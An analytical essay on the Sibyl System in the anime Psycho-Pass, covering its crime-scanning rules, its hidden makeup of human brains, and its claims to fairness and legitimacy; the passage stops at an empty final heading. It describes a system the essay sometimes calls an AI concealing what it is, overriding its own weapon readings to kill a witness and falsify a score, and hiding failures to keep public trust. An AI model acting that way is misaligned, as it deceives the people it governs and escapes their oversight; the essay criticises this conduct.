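# The Sibyl System's hidden nature and Akane Tsunemori's choice in Psycho-Pass

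## The Sibyl System as its citizens know it

*Psycho-Pass* is a Japanese animated television series made by Production I.G for Fuji TV. Its first season ran for 22 episodes from October 2012 to March 2013. Katsuyuki Motohiro was chief director, and Naoyoshi Shiotani was director. Gen Urobuchi created the story, planned the season and wrote its scripts with Makoto Fukami. Aya Takaha is also credited as a writer on episode 12. Two more seasons and several films followed, and Urobuchi returned to write the 2015 film, again with Fukami. In an interview excerpted in Otaku USA Magazine's *Noitamina Interviews Psycho-Pass Director*, Shiotani attributed much of the series' character to Motohiro's background in live-action film and to Urobuchi's own experience and opinions.

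Filippo Cervelli's *Mindless happiness* reports that the two directors of *Psycho-Pass* had been developing a police series with robots since 2009, and that its model shifted towards the cyberpunk film *Ghost in the Shell* when Urobuchi joined in 2011. Drawing on interviews of the time, Nakamura's *Emancipation in postmodernity* (2017) reports that Urobuchi wanted to bring the world of the American novelist Philip K. Dick to anime. The clearest influence is Dick's story "The Minority Report" (1956), in which three clairvoyant mutants foresee crimes and a police unit called Precrime arrests the culprits beforehand.

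The mutants in Philip K. Dick's "The Minority Report" foresee particular crimes, whereas the machines in *Psycho-Pass* measure the present state of a person's mind, and a bad enough measurement is itself grounds for arrest. The police don't have to name a crime that the person is about to commit, so the reading can't be proved wrong by that crime failing to happen.

### From scan to verdict

The story opens in 2112. Japan has cut itself off from other countries, lives on a single engineered crop and leaves most decisions about people to the Sibyl System, which the public believes is an impartial machine (it proves to consist of human brains). Sibyl's work starts with the cymatic scan, which reads a person's mental state remotely. Scanners that look like security cameras stand all over the city, recognise faces and scan whoever passes. Schools, workplaces and hospitals add regular checks,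 and people carry pocket testers. The series is vague about how the scan works. In episode 11 the villain mentions analysing an organism's "force field", and Nakamura notes that the series shows little of the machinery.

The resulting record of a person's mental state is called the Psycho-Pass. Anna Felicia C. Sanchez opens an article on the series and psychiatric disability with a text from the end credits, which describes the Psycho-Pass as "these measured numbers used to judge people's souls". Two parts of the record matter here.

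One part is the Hue, a colour that ordinary people live with. It is clear when the mind is calm and clouds with stress. In episode 2, the heroine's household assistant, a hologram that looks like a pink jellyfish, tells her that her Hue is powder blue. It then forecasts the city's stress level and recommends a supplement. Her friends envy her for keeping a clear Hue with so little effort. They call this "mental beauty" and talk about it as people now talk about a good figure.

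The other part is the Crime Coefficient, a number said to measure how likely a person is to commit a crime. Anyone over the limit of 100 is a latent criminal, whether or not they have done anything, and the state sends them to therapy or confines them. The number is better thought of as an index on a scale that Sibyl alone sets. It cannot be a percentage, because the readings that concern the police are all above 100. Episode 12 shows the inside of an isolation facility, where Yayoi Kunizuka, a musician licensed by Sibyl, sits in a padded cell with screens that display the inmates' latest readings. When a reading worsens, sedating gas comes on automatically and more medication follows. An inmate whose reading stays steady can remain in her room in peace. Kunizuka gets out by joining the police.

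She can do that because the police, the Public Safety Bureau, pair Inspectors, who have clear Psycho-Passes, with Enforcers, who are latent criminals. Enforcers work under Inspectors and do much of the hunting. Catching criminals requires thinking like them, which clouds the mind, so the Bureau gives the work to people Sibyl has already classed as latent criminals. Akane Tsunemori, the main viewpoint character, is an Inspector on her first day, and will later have to decide what to do with the truth about Sibyl. Shinya Kogami, one of her Enforcers, used to be an Inspector. His Crime Coefficient climbed past the limit after a murderer killed one of his men, and he has been after that murderer ever since.

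Both ranks carry the Dominator, a gun with a built-in scanner. When an officer points it at someone, it scans them and sends the data to Sibyl, which sets the gun's mode. If the reading is below the limit, the trigger locks. Above the limit, the gun paralyses, or kills if the reading is high enough to suggest an immediate threat. A third mode is even more destructive. Nakamura stresses that the gun, not its user, determines the mode. The officer can only decline to pull the trigger. The police also have few alternatives when they lose their connection to Sibyl. In episode 3 they enter a factory that its owners have cut off from every network, and they can't identify the killer by a reading or fire a Dominator until they find a workaround.

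Sibyl is also a welfare system. It uses the same data to assign each citizen a career suited to their abilities and temperament. According to Cervelli, who compares its policy to a socialism with full employment and no competition, it also arranges love affairs and marriages. Most citizens seem glad of the system, and free will has come to sound risky to them. Crime has fallen steeply, the legal system has become simpler, and the police force is small. Officially, society has achieved the "greatest happiness for the greatest number of people", a boast that The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Psycho-Pass* entry also highlights.

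### The kidnapped woman

The first episode shows these rules in practice over one night. A man whose reading has set off an alarm kidnaps and rapes a woman. The police corner him and Kogami kills him with his Dominator, which is harsh but is what the system is meant to do. The police then scan the woman and find that hours of terror have raised her Crime Coefficient too. It keeps rising until it reaches the lethal range. Although she has committed no crime, the rules now make her a lawful target, and Kogami aims his Dominator at her.

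Tsunemori has no authority to overrule the reading and no setting on her gun that would spare the woman. She can shoot Kogami, however, because he is a latent criminal and her Dominator will fire on him. She paralyses him, against protocol, then calms the woman by talking to her, and the reading falls. The senior Inspector, Nobuchika Ginoza, then uses the paralysing mode on the woman, and the team takes her in alive.

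In Sibyl's defense, the Crime Coefficient concerns danger, not guilt, and a person out of her mind with fear may well be dangerous. But a few minutes of kind talk could end that danger, and the procedure went straight from the reading to the penalty without allowing for it. The scene also shows how much the number depends on what other people have done to someone. Being a victim can turn a person into a latent criminal, and the state's treatment is then likely to cloud her further, since a cell like Kunizuka's is not a place to get over a trauma. The episode doesn't reveal whether the woman would ever have hurt anybody, and Sibyl's rules don't require anyone to find out.

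### The man the gun will not shoot

In episode 11, Sibyl makes the opposite error and clears a guilty man. Shogo Makishima, who is well-read and courteous, gives people the means to commit the murders they dream of, partly out of curiosity and partly because he despises a population that lets Sibyl make its choices. Kogami has been hunting him for years without knowing his face. Tsunemori, chasing him alone, finds him on a walkway holding her friend Yuki hostage. She aims her Dominator at him, but it locks because his Crime Coefficient is far below the limit.

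Makishima is not surprised. In the dialogue as Cervelli translates it, he explains that his Psycho-Pass has never clouded, whatever he has done, and he supposes that his own body must regard his actions as those of a healthy man. He throws Tsunemori an ordinary hunting gun, which she can fire without anyone's permission, and invites her to kill him by her own decision. He threatens Yuki, but the Dominator's readings still show nothing wrong with him. Tsunemori picks up the hunting gun with shaking hands but fails to stop him, and he kills Yuki in front of her.

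The police call a person like Makishima "criminally asymptomatic", meaning that his Crime Coefficient stays low whatever he does or intends. The Japanese term, *menzai taishitsu*, means something like "a constitution exempt from guilt", and *taishitsu* is the word a doctor would use for an allergic patient's constitution. The term treats the exemption as a fact about his body, which lets the theory behind the scan stand by making him a medical oddity. Another possibility is that the scan has only ever measured some mental disturbance that usually accompanies criminality, rather than criminality itself, and that Makishima commits murder without being disturbed.

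Cervelli reads Tsunemori's failure as an inability to disobey Sibyl. That may be a little harsh, since a new officer with an unfamiliar weapon and a friend in the line of fire has other reasons to hesitate. But there is some truth in Makishima's taunt. Police who let a gun judge for them get no practice in judging for themselves, so nobody is prepared to offer a second opinion when the gun is wrong.

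He also quickly sees that his immunity can be copied. In episodes 14 and 15, his associates hand out helmets that copy bystanders' low readings and present them as the wearer's own. One wearer kills a woman in public without his reading setting off an alarm. The attacks multiply, citizens start taking revenge in the name of self-defence, and soon the Bureau is putting down riots. Sibyl might have tolerated one asymptomatic man as a rare exception, but the helmets extend his immunity to other people.

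### What Urobuchi said he was making

In October 2012, a week after the first broadcast, Urobuchi told Tadashi Sudo of the website Anime! Anime! that the series was not a critique of a controlled society. He described it, in Nakamura's translation, as being about a "world where people are saved by the control and become happy". He added that such a world produces distortions, which the old-fashioned detectives are there to deal with. A few weeks earlier, Motohiro had similarly described to the same site a people who are wholly subject to numbers and feel no strain from it. In the official guidebook of 2013, he called the setting a mixture of Google and Disneyland.

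Fukami gave the same account much later, on a programme that the channel Animax streamed in December 2019. He said that Urobuchi had meant the series to be more than "a mere dystopia" and to look earnestly at how such technology would affect every part of life. Morrissy's *Psycho-Pass Writer, AI Researcher Discuss Fact vs. Fiction of Sibyl System* reports the remark in English, drawing on the Japanese news site Mantan-Web. This is indirect evidence of Urobuchi's intent, but it agrees with what he said himself in 2012, so there seems little reason to doubt it.

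In a 2016 magazine article, the anime historian Jonathan Clements quotes Urobuchi describing Sibyl's Japan as a utopia that makes its people happy by "putting a lid on knowledge", but does not say where the interview appeared. In the same passage, Urobuchi says that intelligent people do not fit in there, and that those who devote themselves to knowledge end up as criminals or drop out of the career track. The idea has a firmer source in the Japanese *SF Magazine*, where Urobuchi told Sanzo Kusaka in 2014 that he had built everything as a "world where peace is kept by not making people think", in Cervelli's translation.

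The plot bears him out. The government discourages the study of history and has edited the records that remain online. Sibyl has abolished the universities. Joji Saiga, a former professor, has retreated to the mountains. His lectures on the criminal mind are so good that they can cloud listeners' Hues, so Ginoza is furious when Kogami takes Tsunemori to hear him. Kogami, and Ginoza's father before him, lost their clear Psycho-Passes by being thorough detectives. People can be penalized for thinking without breaking any rule against it, because the scanners register the strain it causes.

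Cervelli argues that whether this society is a utopia or a dystopia depends on a person's place in it. Contented citizens live in a utopia, while latent criminals live in the nightmare that makes that utopia possible. Nakamura, drawing on Michel Foucault's work on how states govern through health and safety, argues that care and control are the same thing in this society, so the cheerful jellyfish is as much an instrument of power as the gun. Urobuchi's remarks fit Cervelli's reading better, because he grants that the happiness is real. He also told Heidi Kemps, in *Gen Urobuchi* (2014), that "fear" was among the most important themes he wanted to convey, and that Makishima's sense of not belonging came from fear. He thought Makishima could have found happiness and freedom in our own world.

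The Bureau also hides Sibyl's own mistakes from the public. In episode 13, Ginoza reports to Joshu Kasei, the head of the Bureau, that a Dominator refused to fire on a murderer. She tells him that whether a system works perfectly matters less than whether people continue to trust that it does. She adds that the public sees only the lowest level of Sibyl, the officers with their Dominators, and that if the officers begin to doubt the Dominators, everyone will eventually doubt the social order. Ginoza agrees to submit a different report.

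## What Sibyl is made of, and why

In the same conversation in episode 13, Kasei tells Ginoza part of another reason for hushing up the failed Dominator. Makishima is not the first of his kind. Three years earlier, in what the police call the Specimen Case, someone plastinated murder victims and displayed the bodies in public. Kogami lost his Enforcer during that investigation. Kasei now says the culprit was Kozaburo Toma, a schoolteacher who was also criminally asymptomatic. He was never convicted, and officially he vanished. She orders Ginoza to take Makishima alive.

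The order is strange because the Bureau kills people for bad Psycho-Pass readings, yet its head wants a murderer delivered unharmed and doesn't tell Ginoza why.

### Under Nona Tower

The helmet riots are a diversion to keep the police busy while Makishima and his hacker, Choe Gu-sung, break into Nona Tower, the Ministry of Welfare building that houses Sibyl. Kogami, Tsunemori and an Enforcer named Shusei Kagari go in after them. On the top floor, Makishima beats Kogami in a fight, but Tsunemori knocks Makishima out from behind with one of the helmets. Kogami wants her to kill him, but she arrests him instead, which gives Kasei the prisoner she wanted.

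Kagari has gone down to the basement. *The Gates of Judgment*, a page on the fan-written Psycho-Pass Wiki, gives the fullest account of what happens there. A staircase leads below the fourth basement level, supposedly the lowest, and at the bottom Choe has opened the last door and is filming what lies behind it. He sees no need to blow anything up because he thinks showing the public the footage will be enough to bring Sibyl down. Then Kasei walks in and kills him with a Dominator. Choe's shot tears off her outer layers, revealing a robot underneath. When she aims the Dominator at Kagari, it is set only to paralyse, so she overrides it and kills him in its most destructive mode. In the next episode, she orders Ginoza to find out where Kagari has gone.

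Choe thinks Sibyl depends on its secret to survive, and Kasei has already told Ginoza much the same about public trust.

### Toma's offer

In episode 17, Kasei confronts Makishima on the aircraft carrying him away and surprises him by introducing herself as Kozaburo Toma, whom he knew at the school where Toma taught. Toma explains that Sibyl is a network of human brains taken from criminally asymptomatic people, including his own, and that it has been running for more than fifty years. Lost in Anime's *Psycho-Pass – 17* (2013) mentions that human brains wired into the system had been among its reviewer's guesses that week. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Kozaburo Toma*, the police had in fact caught Toma, and he embraced absorption into Sibyl because the alternative was death. He now invites Makishima to join.

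Game Rant (2022) puts the known number of brains at 247. A viewer commenting on the Lost in Anime review gave the same figure in the week of the broadcast, so it very likely comes from the episode itself. Game Rant also reports a count of about 2,601 slots in the pictures of the core, which would leave room for many more brains.

The members take turns as Kasei. Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Joshu Kasei* explains that her body has several copies and that one brain operates it at a time. Each member keeps their own personality, habits and way of talking while operating it. Kasei once calls herself *boku*, a word for "I" that boys and men normally use, possibly because Toma was speaking. The current occupant can report to the others and take part in their decisions through a port in the headrest of her office chair. It is much less clear how the members divide the daily work of judging a whole country.

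Makishima turns the offer down. *Law and Algorithmic Futures in Psycho-Pass* (Siddiqui, 2026) paraphrases him as saying he would rather be a player in the game of life than an umpire. He then breaks the android's limbs with his bare hands, kills Toma, escapes and calls Kogami.

Makishima's reason fits his earlier statements. He admires people who act on their own will and take the consequences, and an umpire has nothing at stake. But the reason also flatters him, because in episode 10 he acted more like an umpire than a player. He helped set up a hunt in which a wealthy cyborg stalked Kogami through an abandoned subway station, then watched from above and adjusted the odds so that Kogami had a chance. Luisa Aparisi-França (2020), in *No Rest for the Wicked*, thinks Sibyl was right to try to recruit him because he and it are "one and the same", since both get other people to do their violence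 for them. That goes a little too far, because Sibyl offered him permanent, secret power over everyone in Japan and he refused it while he was its prisoner.

The revelation has its weak points. The Lost in Anime reviewer found parts of it surprising and other parts "pretty predictable". Brains in tanks are an old device, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction has a heading for them, "Brain in a Box". It is also hard to believe that 247 brains, however well connected, could monitor the minds of an entire country, or that the founders of an orderly state would staff it with murderers.

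Still, the series has prepared for the twist. The cyborg in the subway has already shown that a person can survive the loss of nearly all of his body, and the series had yet to explain why Kasei wanted Makishima alive. The same reviewer, who found the series short on originality, thought the explanation fit. The twist also changes what is wrong with Sibyl. Until then, the problem seemed to be that a machine was measuring people without understanding them. From episode 17 on, viewers know that people determine the number, and that someone can ask them for their reasons.

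### Sibyl's reasons

Tsunemori hears them in episode 20. Sibyl brings her to the core that Kagari died for seeing, because it wants her help in catching Makishima. It admits that some of its members committed worse crimes than his, and she is horrified.

The argument starts from the premise that if Sibyl's scan relies on how most minds behave, Sibyl will eventually encounter a mind that behaves differently, and more practice on ordinary people won't help. Sibyl could kill such people when it finds them or keep trying to improve the scan, but it prefers to recruit them. In the subtitles quoted in Angry Anime Bitches' *Psycho-Pass Episode 20*, it says the most logical conclusion is that those who deviate from the system can be trusted to manage it.

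Sibyl expects its recruits to be better judges. Game Rant lists the conditions of membership as a personality outside society's norms, an asymptomatic constitution, and the ability to decide without empathy or sympathy. The last condition is meant to keep judges from being swayed by the accused. Sibyl also expects recruitment to close the gap in its coverage, since each recruit is one fewer person at large whom the scanners cannot read. If it found and recruited them all, everyone in Japan would be either readable by the scanners or part of Sibyl.

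Sibyl recruits people it cannot judge and makes them judges. Toma's constitution, which kept the system from reading him while he lived in the city, qualified him for the tank. He did not have to show that he was wise or fair. He only had to be unreadable, and someone had to notice. This kind of recruitment favours killers, because a harmless asymptomatic person scans like any other calm citizen, and the police will notice only those who do something terrible and leave evidence that an old-fashioned detective can follow. Sibyl evidently has other ways to find such people later on, since an asymptomatic Inspector, Arata Shindo, works for it in the third season. Anime News Network's *Psycho-Pass 3* describes collecting asymptomatic people's brains as Sibyl's hidden objective.

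Recruitment doesn't solve the problem very well. After fifty years and 247 recruits, Tsunemori's Dominator still locked when she aimed it at Makishima. Adding new members had not enabled the scanners to recognise others like them, so Sibyl can only remove its exceptions one at a time, and each of them has to join or die. Toma agreed to join, and Sibyl seems to have assumed that Makishima would too, though being invisible to the same scanner didn't mean the two men wanted the same things.

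Toma also weakens the case for judges without sympathy. According to the Psycho-Pass Wiki's biography, he strangled his twin sister at fourteen and kept her in a freezer so that he could go on talking to her. Years later he killed the head of a charity, whom he took for a wicked sorcerer trying to part them. This account probably draws on a prequel novel, so it deserves less weight than the series. A man like that may feel nothing for a stranger in front of a Dominator, but he has violent attachments of his own, which Sibyl doesn't mention in its argument.

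Aparisi-França finds a contradiction in how Sibyl judges people. It values the asymptomatic for what their brains might contribute and condemns everyone else for what they might do, regardless of what anyone in either group has done. Strictly speaking, Sibyl considers the future in both cases, but it unfairly looks for usefulness in one group and danger in the other. It accepts Toma because he is useful, despite his several murders. A latent criminal who has hurt nobody can be useful too, but the most she can become is an Enforcer under an Inspector's supervision.

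The second season (2014), written by Tow Ubukata and Jun Kumagai with Urobuchi credited only as a supervisor, raises a different difficulty. In its finale an intruder, Kirito Kamui, gets into the core and points a Dominator at several of the brains, which read above 300. Jacob Chapman, in *Psycho-Pass 2 Episode 11*, objects that the first season rules out such brains, because Sibyl's members are all criminally asymptomatic. Their readings stay low whatever they do, and medicine can neither create nor cure the condition.

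Chapman seems to be right that the two seasons conflict. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *What Color?*, Sibyl authorises a new, collective kind of Psycho-Pass in that scene and then destroys some of its own brains to lower its reading. The new measure might well condemn people whom the old one had cleared, but it did not yet exist earlier in the episode, when Kamui got a lethal reading from Kasei's body while Misako Togane, another asymptomatic member, was operating it. Since different people wrote the two seasons, the first is the better guide to Urobuchi's Sibyl.

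### A computer, a committee or one mind

Chapman also thinks that Sibyl changed character between the seasons, from "a matrix of individuals" to "a big computer". Tsunemori could be talking to either of these in the basement, or to a single group mind.

The public believes Sibyl is a computer, and is partly right. Cameras recognise faces, and the gas in Kunizuka's cell comes on automatically. Some kind of scan must also have existed before anyone could be invisible to it, so the machinery is probably older than Sibyl's first asymptomatic member. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls Sibyl a computer that incorporates human brains. Toma is a component on that description, but he remembers his old acquaintance, uses his own name and complains about how hard it was to find a copy of *Gulliver's Travels*.

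Those details suit a committee better. Members join, speak for themselves when they use Kasei's body, and plug into her chair to hear what the others have decided. Sibyl keeps running after Makishima kills Toma. In Chapman's reading, the members were forced to live by the world's values and now want to impose their own. He also thinks they care more about looking perfect than about governing well, which is very close to what Kasei told Ginoza in episode 13.

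The evidence for a group mind comes mostly from episode 20, where Sibyl speaks to Tsunemori as "we" and explains itself as one thing with one purpose. No one speaks as Toma or as any other individual. The Angry Anime Bitches reviewer describes Sibyl as a "sentient mass of brains", and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction refers readers to its entry on hive minds. But a panel of judges also says "we" when it delivers a ruling. Perhaps the members do merge to some degree while connected, but they separate again whenever one of them goes out as Kasei, with personality intact. The committee therefore remains the description that explains most of the first season.

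Sibyl is a committee, so when it excuses a murderer and gives him a seat, its members have made a choice and could have chosen otherwise. If Sibyl were only a computer, its refusal to fire on him would be a malfunction that someone should repair.

Fukami, Urobuchi's co-writer, has questioned how much of a person would survive in a tank. Morrissy reports that on the 2019 Animax programme he brought up a theory that the brain is like a radio receiver tuned to the rest of the body, and that consciousness therefore does not reside in the brain alone. If this is right, Toma should be much less like himself without his body than he appears in episode 17. The other guest, the AI researcher Ko Ishiyama, thought that an artificial intelligence on Sibyl's level might be possible one day if scientists reverse-engineered the human brain, whereas Sibyl's builders used actual brains.

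Sibyl is built from human brains, so "artificial intelligence" is an awkward name for it. Siddiqui describes Sibyl as halfway between biological and mechanical and concedes that it may not be artificial in the usual sense. The article still uses the term because "AI" has no single accepted definition and because Sibyl acts without human intervention, decides independently and improves itself. The claim about human intervention is doubtful, since the brains are human and intervene constantly. The term fits the scanners and the automatic gas well enough, but using it for all of Sibyl repeats the official story that no person decides whom the police may shoot.

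## Whether Sibyl is objective, and whether it has a right to rule

Sibyl's members decide whom the police may shoot, so it matters whether they are fair. In episode 17, according to the Swedish blog Anarkokapitalist (2014), Makishima tells Toma that the public accepted Sibyl as an impartial machine, when it is really a collection of brains making arbitrary decisions with human egos. Toma answers that Sibyl is entirely fair because its members judge people from the position of "those who transcend mankind".

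That is only a boast, but Sibyl's other remarks supply a better argument:

1. A judge who feels no sympathy judges without favour, and Sibyl admits only such judges.
2. Every judge has quirks, but joining hundreds of minds cancels them out.
3. The result is a safe country of contented people, while the world outside is at war.
4. Whoever judges fairly and governs this well may rule.

The case for Sibyl has some merit. Human judges have favourites and bad days, and most people would rather live under Sibyl than in a war zone. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *The Place Where Justice Is Found*, even Tsunemori says in episode 20 that she understands why the system is necessary, though not how anyone could justify it.

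### Judges without sympathy

In episode 19, Kogami visits Saiga, a former professor, who compares Sibyl to the ideal bureaucrat described by the German sociologist Max Weber, an official who works "without anger or fondness" in the blog's transcript. Saiga adds that the comparison holds only if what everyone knows about Sibyl is true.

Even if Sibyl's members were as cold as Toma claims, they wouldn't be neutral. A neutral judge has nothing to gain from the verdict, but a judge who feels nothing for the accused may still have much to gain. Sibyl's members think their rule depends on who finds out about them, so when Kagari walked into the core, they had to decide what to do with a witness who could expose them. Most legal systems forbid people to judge their own case, even if they can do it without emotion.

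A judge can also learn from sympathy. Tsunemori could calm the kidnapped woman in episode 1 because she recognised the woman's fear. Someone who couldn't imagine that fear would have had only the number to judge her by. Drawing on the legal scholar Elizabeth Englezos, Siddiqui similarly argues that interpretation relies on social and cultural context, which the data used by algorithms leave out.

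### What averaging does

The claim about joining minds is half right, because combining judgments reduces independent errors but not shared ones. The following numbers are illustrative, since the series gives none. Suppose 200 judges each estimate a person's Crime Coefficient. Each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and all the judges also overestimate by 5 points for some shared reason. Averaging divides the random error by the square root of the number of judges, reducing it to 10/√200, or about 0.7 points. The shared error remains 5 points because it is the same in every estimate. Filling all 2,601 or so slots in Sibyl's core would reduce the random error to about 0.2 points but leave the shared error unchanged.

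Suppose a woman ought to score 97, just under the limit of 100. If the random errors follow a bell curve, one of these judges alone would put her over the limit about 58 times in 100. The panel, whose answers cluster tightly around 102, would do so more than 99 times in 100, so she would be better off with the single judge. Yet the panel would look more trustworthy, because it would give nearly the same answer every time.

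Sibyl's members may well share a bias of this kind, since Sibyl picks them for one trait. Their beliefs differ, which Sibyl says it values, and this variety should help with errors that come from beliefs. But their minds all scan as calm whatever they do, and their work is largely to decide what other people's agitation means. If they misread it, they are likely to do so in the same direction. The series shows too little of their deliberations to prove that they do.

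### Three times Sibyl set the gun itself

Sibyl's accuracy matters less if its members can ignore the reading. In the first season they do so at least three times.

Kagari is the first victim. Kasei overrode the gun's restrictions, as The Fandom Post (2013) also reports, and killed him because he had seen the brains, although his mental state did not warrant it.

In episode 18, Kasei takes Kogami off the Makishima case, and Ginoza tries to protect him by transferring him to another division. Kasei finds out and orders Ginoza to shoot him. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Promises Written in Water*, Ginoza's Dominator reads Kogami at 265.8, which calls only for paralysis. Kasei then interferes with the gun, the reading becomes 329.4, and the gun turns lethal. Tsunemori saves Kogami by paralysing him first with her own Dominator, and tells Ginoza his gun is probably broken. Angry Anime Bitches'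 *Psycho Pass Episode 18 A Promise Written on Water* (2013) adds that Kasei did this in front of a crowd of police staff.

This is more damaging than Kagari's death in one respect, because Kasei changed the number as well as the mode. Tsunemori's gun, pointed at Kogami moments after Ginoza's, still only paralysed him. That makes it hard to argue that Kogami's mind clouded because a colleague aimed at him, much as the kidnapped woman's did. Anyone who looked only at Ginoza's reading would have seen a lawful killing.

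The last case is merciful. Before the final confrontation with Makishima, Tsunemori persuades Sibyl to keep her Dominator unlocked and in paralysing mode whatever her target's Crime Coefficient, as BetaSeries' *Blood-stained Reward* recounts. She wants to be able to stop both Makishima, for whom the gun would otherwise lock, and Kogami, whom it might otherwise kill. She has already persuaded Sibyl to withdraw its execution order on Kogami if she takes Makishima alive. Parvez Alam, writing for the Dutch arts organisation Mediamatic, notes that she and Sibyl both call the arrangement an "exception".

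If Sibyl can make an exception and unlock a Dominator against Makishima, it could have unlocked Tsunemori's on the walkway in episode 11, while Yuki was still alive. Perhaps none of its members was paying attention in time. But they had known for decades that people like Makishima existed, and they gave their officers no way to request an exception.

All legal systems allow some discretion. Prosecutors drop charges and presidents grant pardons, but they do it under their own names and others can criticise them for it. Sibyl's members exercise their discretion through a device that everyone takes for a measuring instrument. They still do so in *Psycho-Pass 3: First Inspector* (2020), which Urobuchi did not write. Sibyl bypasses its own rules and orders Arata Shindo to kill a captured enemy, then lets him make an arrest when he refuses. Siddiqui takes the scene as evidence that officers keep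 some autonomy, but it is also evidence that Sibyl does not consider itself bound by the device's reading.

### Kamui's question

Kirito Kamui, the antagonist of the second season, asks whether Sibyl can judge itself. After a plane crash in his childhood, surgeons rebuilt him with parts of many other people, so the scanners can't read him as one person. In the finale he asks Sibyl whether it can see his colour and its own.

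Either answer to the question creates a problem for Sibyl. If it says that only individuals have a Psycho-Pass, it can't judge Kamui and so can't claim to cover everyone. If it says that a group can have one, then Sibyl, as a group, must have one too. Sibyl accepts that groups can be measured and lowers its own reading from 307.4 to 0 by sacrificing some of its brains, according to Psycho-Pass Wiki.

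Few rulers have submitted to their own law at such a loss to themselves, and Sibyl deserves some credit for that. But it also authorised the new measure, chose which members to destroy and stayed in power because of the result. Its score of zero isn't very reassuring either, because Psycho-Pass Wiki gives the same score for Makishima when Kogami aims at him in Nona Tower, and Makishima's low readings were the original reason to doubt the number.

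Siddiqui reads the episode as pointing towards accountability, in which a successful challenge returns authority to citizens. That seems too hopeful, since Kamui dies, the public learns nothing, and Siddiqui concedes that ordinary citizens still have no role in it. Kamui may also have asked for the wrong thing. People don't expect judges to be able to convict themselves. Appeal courts, newspapers and voters exist because judges probably won't, and Sibyl has left no comparable check in place.

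### Safety, contentment and who counts

Sibyl can point to real results, but it keeps the record of them itself, and it helped to cause some of the crimes it prevents. Siddiqui notes that the kidnapper in episode 1 goes ahead because he thinks Sibyl's verdict has already settled his future and he has nothing left to lose. Siddiqui also cites the criminologist Mark A. Wood, who used *Psycho-Pass* in 2019 to describe what he called "algorithmic tyranny", a society where algorithms do most of the classifying and crime becomes a type of data. Wood builds on John Cheney-Lippold's idea of "measurable types", templates that set the limits of who a person can be. "Latent criminal" is such a type under Sibyl. The label doesn't describe anything a person has done, but it determines where she lives and whether she can work.

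Wood's phrase describes Sibyl's everyday work well, but it fits the killing of Kagari less well because a person set aside the classification and made the decision instead.

Contentment is hard to assess for a similar reason. The scanners pick out people strained by doubt, so those who remain free are bound to look contented. Random Curiosity's fan review of episode 13, *「深淵からの招待」 (Shinen kara no Shoutai)*, raises the possibility that Sibyl has a built-in safeguard that increases the Crime Coefficient of anyone who questions it. Sibyl wouldn't need such a safeguard if doubt were stressful enough to raise the coefficient by itself.

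The comparison with the world outside is weak too. Siddiqui likens Sibyl's rule to the bargain in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), where people accept a sovereign to escape a war of all against all. In the 2015 film, which Urobuchi co-wrote, Sibyl extends its rule to a country torn by civil war, and by Siddiqui's account it has contributed to that conflict. If so, Sibyl can't fairly cite the disorder there as a reason for people at home to obey it.

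Several of these authors compare Sibyl with predictive policing, the use of data to forecast crimes or offenders. Lee (2026), in *Is Justice Just Data*, treats the series as a warning that lawmakers could heed before a disaster instead of after one. Siddiqui makes a more specific comparison, noting that police forces keep their tools secret and that the tools treat arrest records as records of offences, so heavily policed people keep looking dangerous. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A score used as Sibyl uses the Crime Coefficient would be a clear candidate for the ban. But Sibyl also differs from real tools in important ways. Real tools infer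 risk from records, while Sibyl claims to read the mind directly. People assessed by real tools can usually still go to court, and the software does not execute anyone on the spot. Most importantly, critics of predictive policing worry about human prejudice in the data, which an audit might find, whereas an audit of Sibyl's data would miss the members who overrule it.

### Complicated or hidden

A decision-maker is opaque when the people it judges cannot inspect how it works. Opacity can come from complexity, when people could see all the workings and still not follow them, or from concealment, when they could understand the workings but someone hides them. Patients take medicines they don't understand because chemists and regulators who do understand them can check. Concealment needs a different remedy because it keeps the experts out as well.

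Sibyl's most important secret, that it is made of human brains, is easy to understand. Choe needed no training to recognize what he was filming on his phone. Citizens think the system is opaque because it is complicated, which is true of some parts, such as the scan. As Nakamura describes it, the state asks them to trust an advanced body of knowledge as perfect while they know very little about it.

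Sibyl gains from the confusion, because people who think a decision is too technical for them don't ask who made it. Alam observes that the official story explains away failures as glitches and emergencies, with human officers there as a safety net. Tsunemori uses the same story when she tells Ginoza that his gun is broken. The lie is kind and gets everyone out of the room, but it also makes Kasei's attempt to have a man killed look like an equipment fault.

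Saiga suspects something like this. In episode 19 he cites Weber to Kogami again, this time on how a bureaucracy rules through knowledge and strengthens its position by keeping that knowledge secret. He says Makishima was trying to take that advantage away.

### Being trusted and having the right

Weber is also the main source of a common confusion between being accepted as legitimate and having a right to rule. He called an order legitimate if the people under it believe that it binds them. This definition helps explain why people obey, but it doesn't settle whether they should. A successful fraud can be legitimate in Weber's sense for as long as nobody finds out. Kasei thinks in these terms when she puts public trust ahead of perfection. She is right that public trust keeps Sibyl in power, but that trust does not give Sibyl a right to rule.

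Sibyl cannot derive a right to rule from its citizens' consent, because they have not consented to what it actually is. Alam argues that their consent rests on the fiction of an objective machine. Hobbes's subjects at least know which man or assembly they are authorising. Sibyl hides what is in the basement because it evidently expects the public to care about that and not only about results.

*Mindless happiness* adds that citizens have hardly thought about the matter. Cervelli argues that they have given up critical thought for a comfortable life, and that Sibyl's justice leaves no room to debate what crime is or whether arresting people in advance is legitimate. In a conversation from episode 17, which Cervelli translates, Kogami tells Tsunemori that people noticed their society's risks but pretended they hadn't, in order to stay sane. If he is right, the public shares some of the blame,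 but ignoring a danger is different from agreeing to it, particularly when the state would treat any open worry as a symptom.

Hourigan (2018), in *The symptoms of the just*, starts from the disappearance of the courts and describes Sibyl as a "legal formalism unmoored from social recognition". Legal formalism treats a decision as valid because it follows from the system's own rules, whatever anyone thinks of it. In a courtroom the accused can answer, the judge has to give reasons, and the public can watch. Sibyl has replaced all this with surveillance and force, so no one ever gives its verdicts considered agreement. Hourigan concludes that wider recognition constantly threatens Sibyl's legitimacy, which explains why Choe's footage was so dangerous. "Formalism" may be too generous a term, though, because Kasei breaks the rules when they produce an inconvenient result, whereas a formalist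 judge would follow them.

### A policy that has to stay secret

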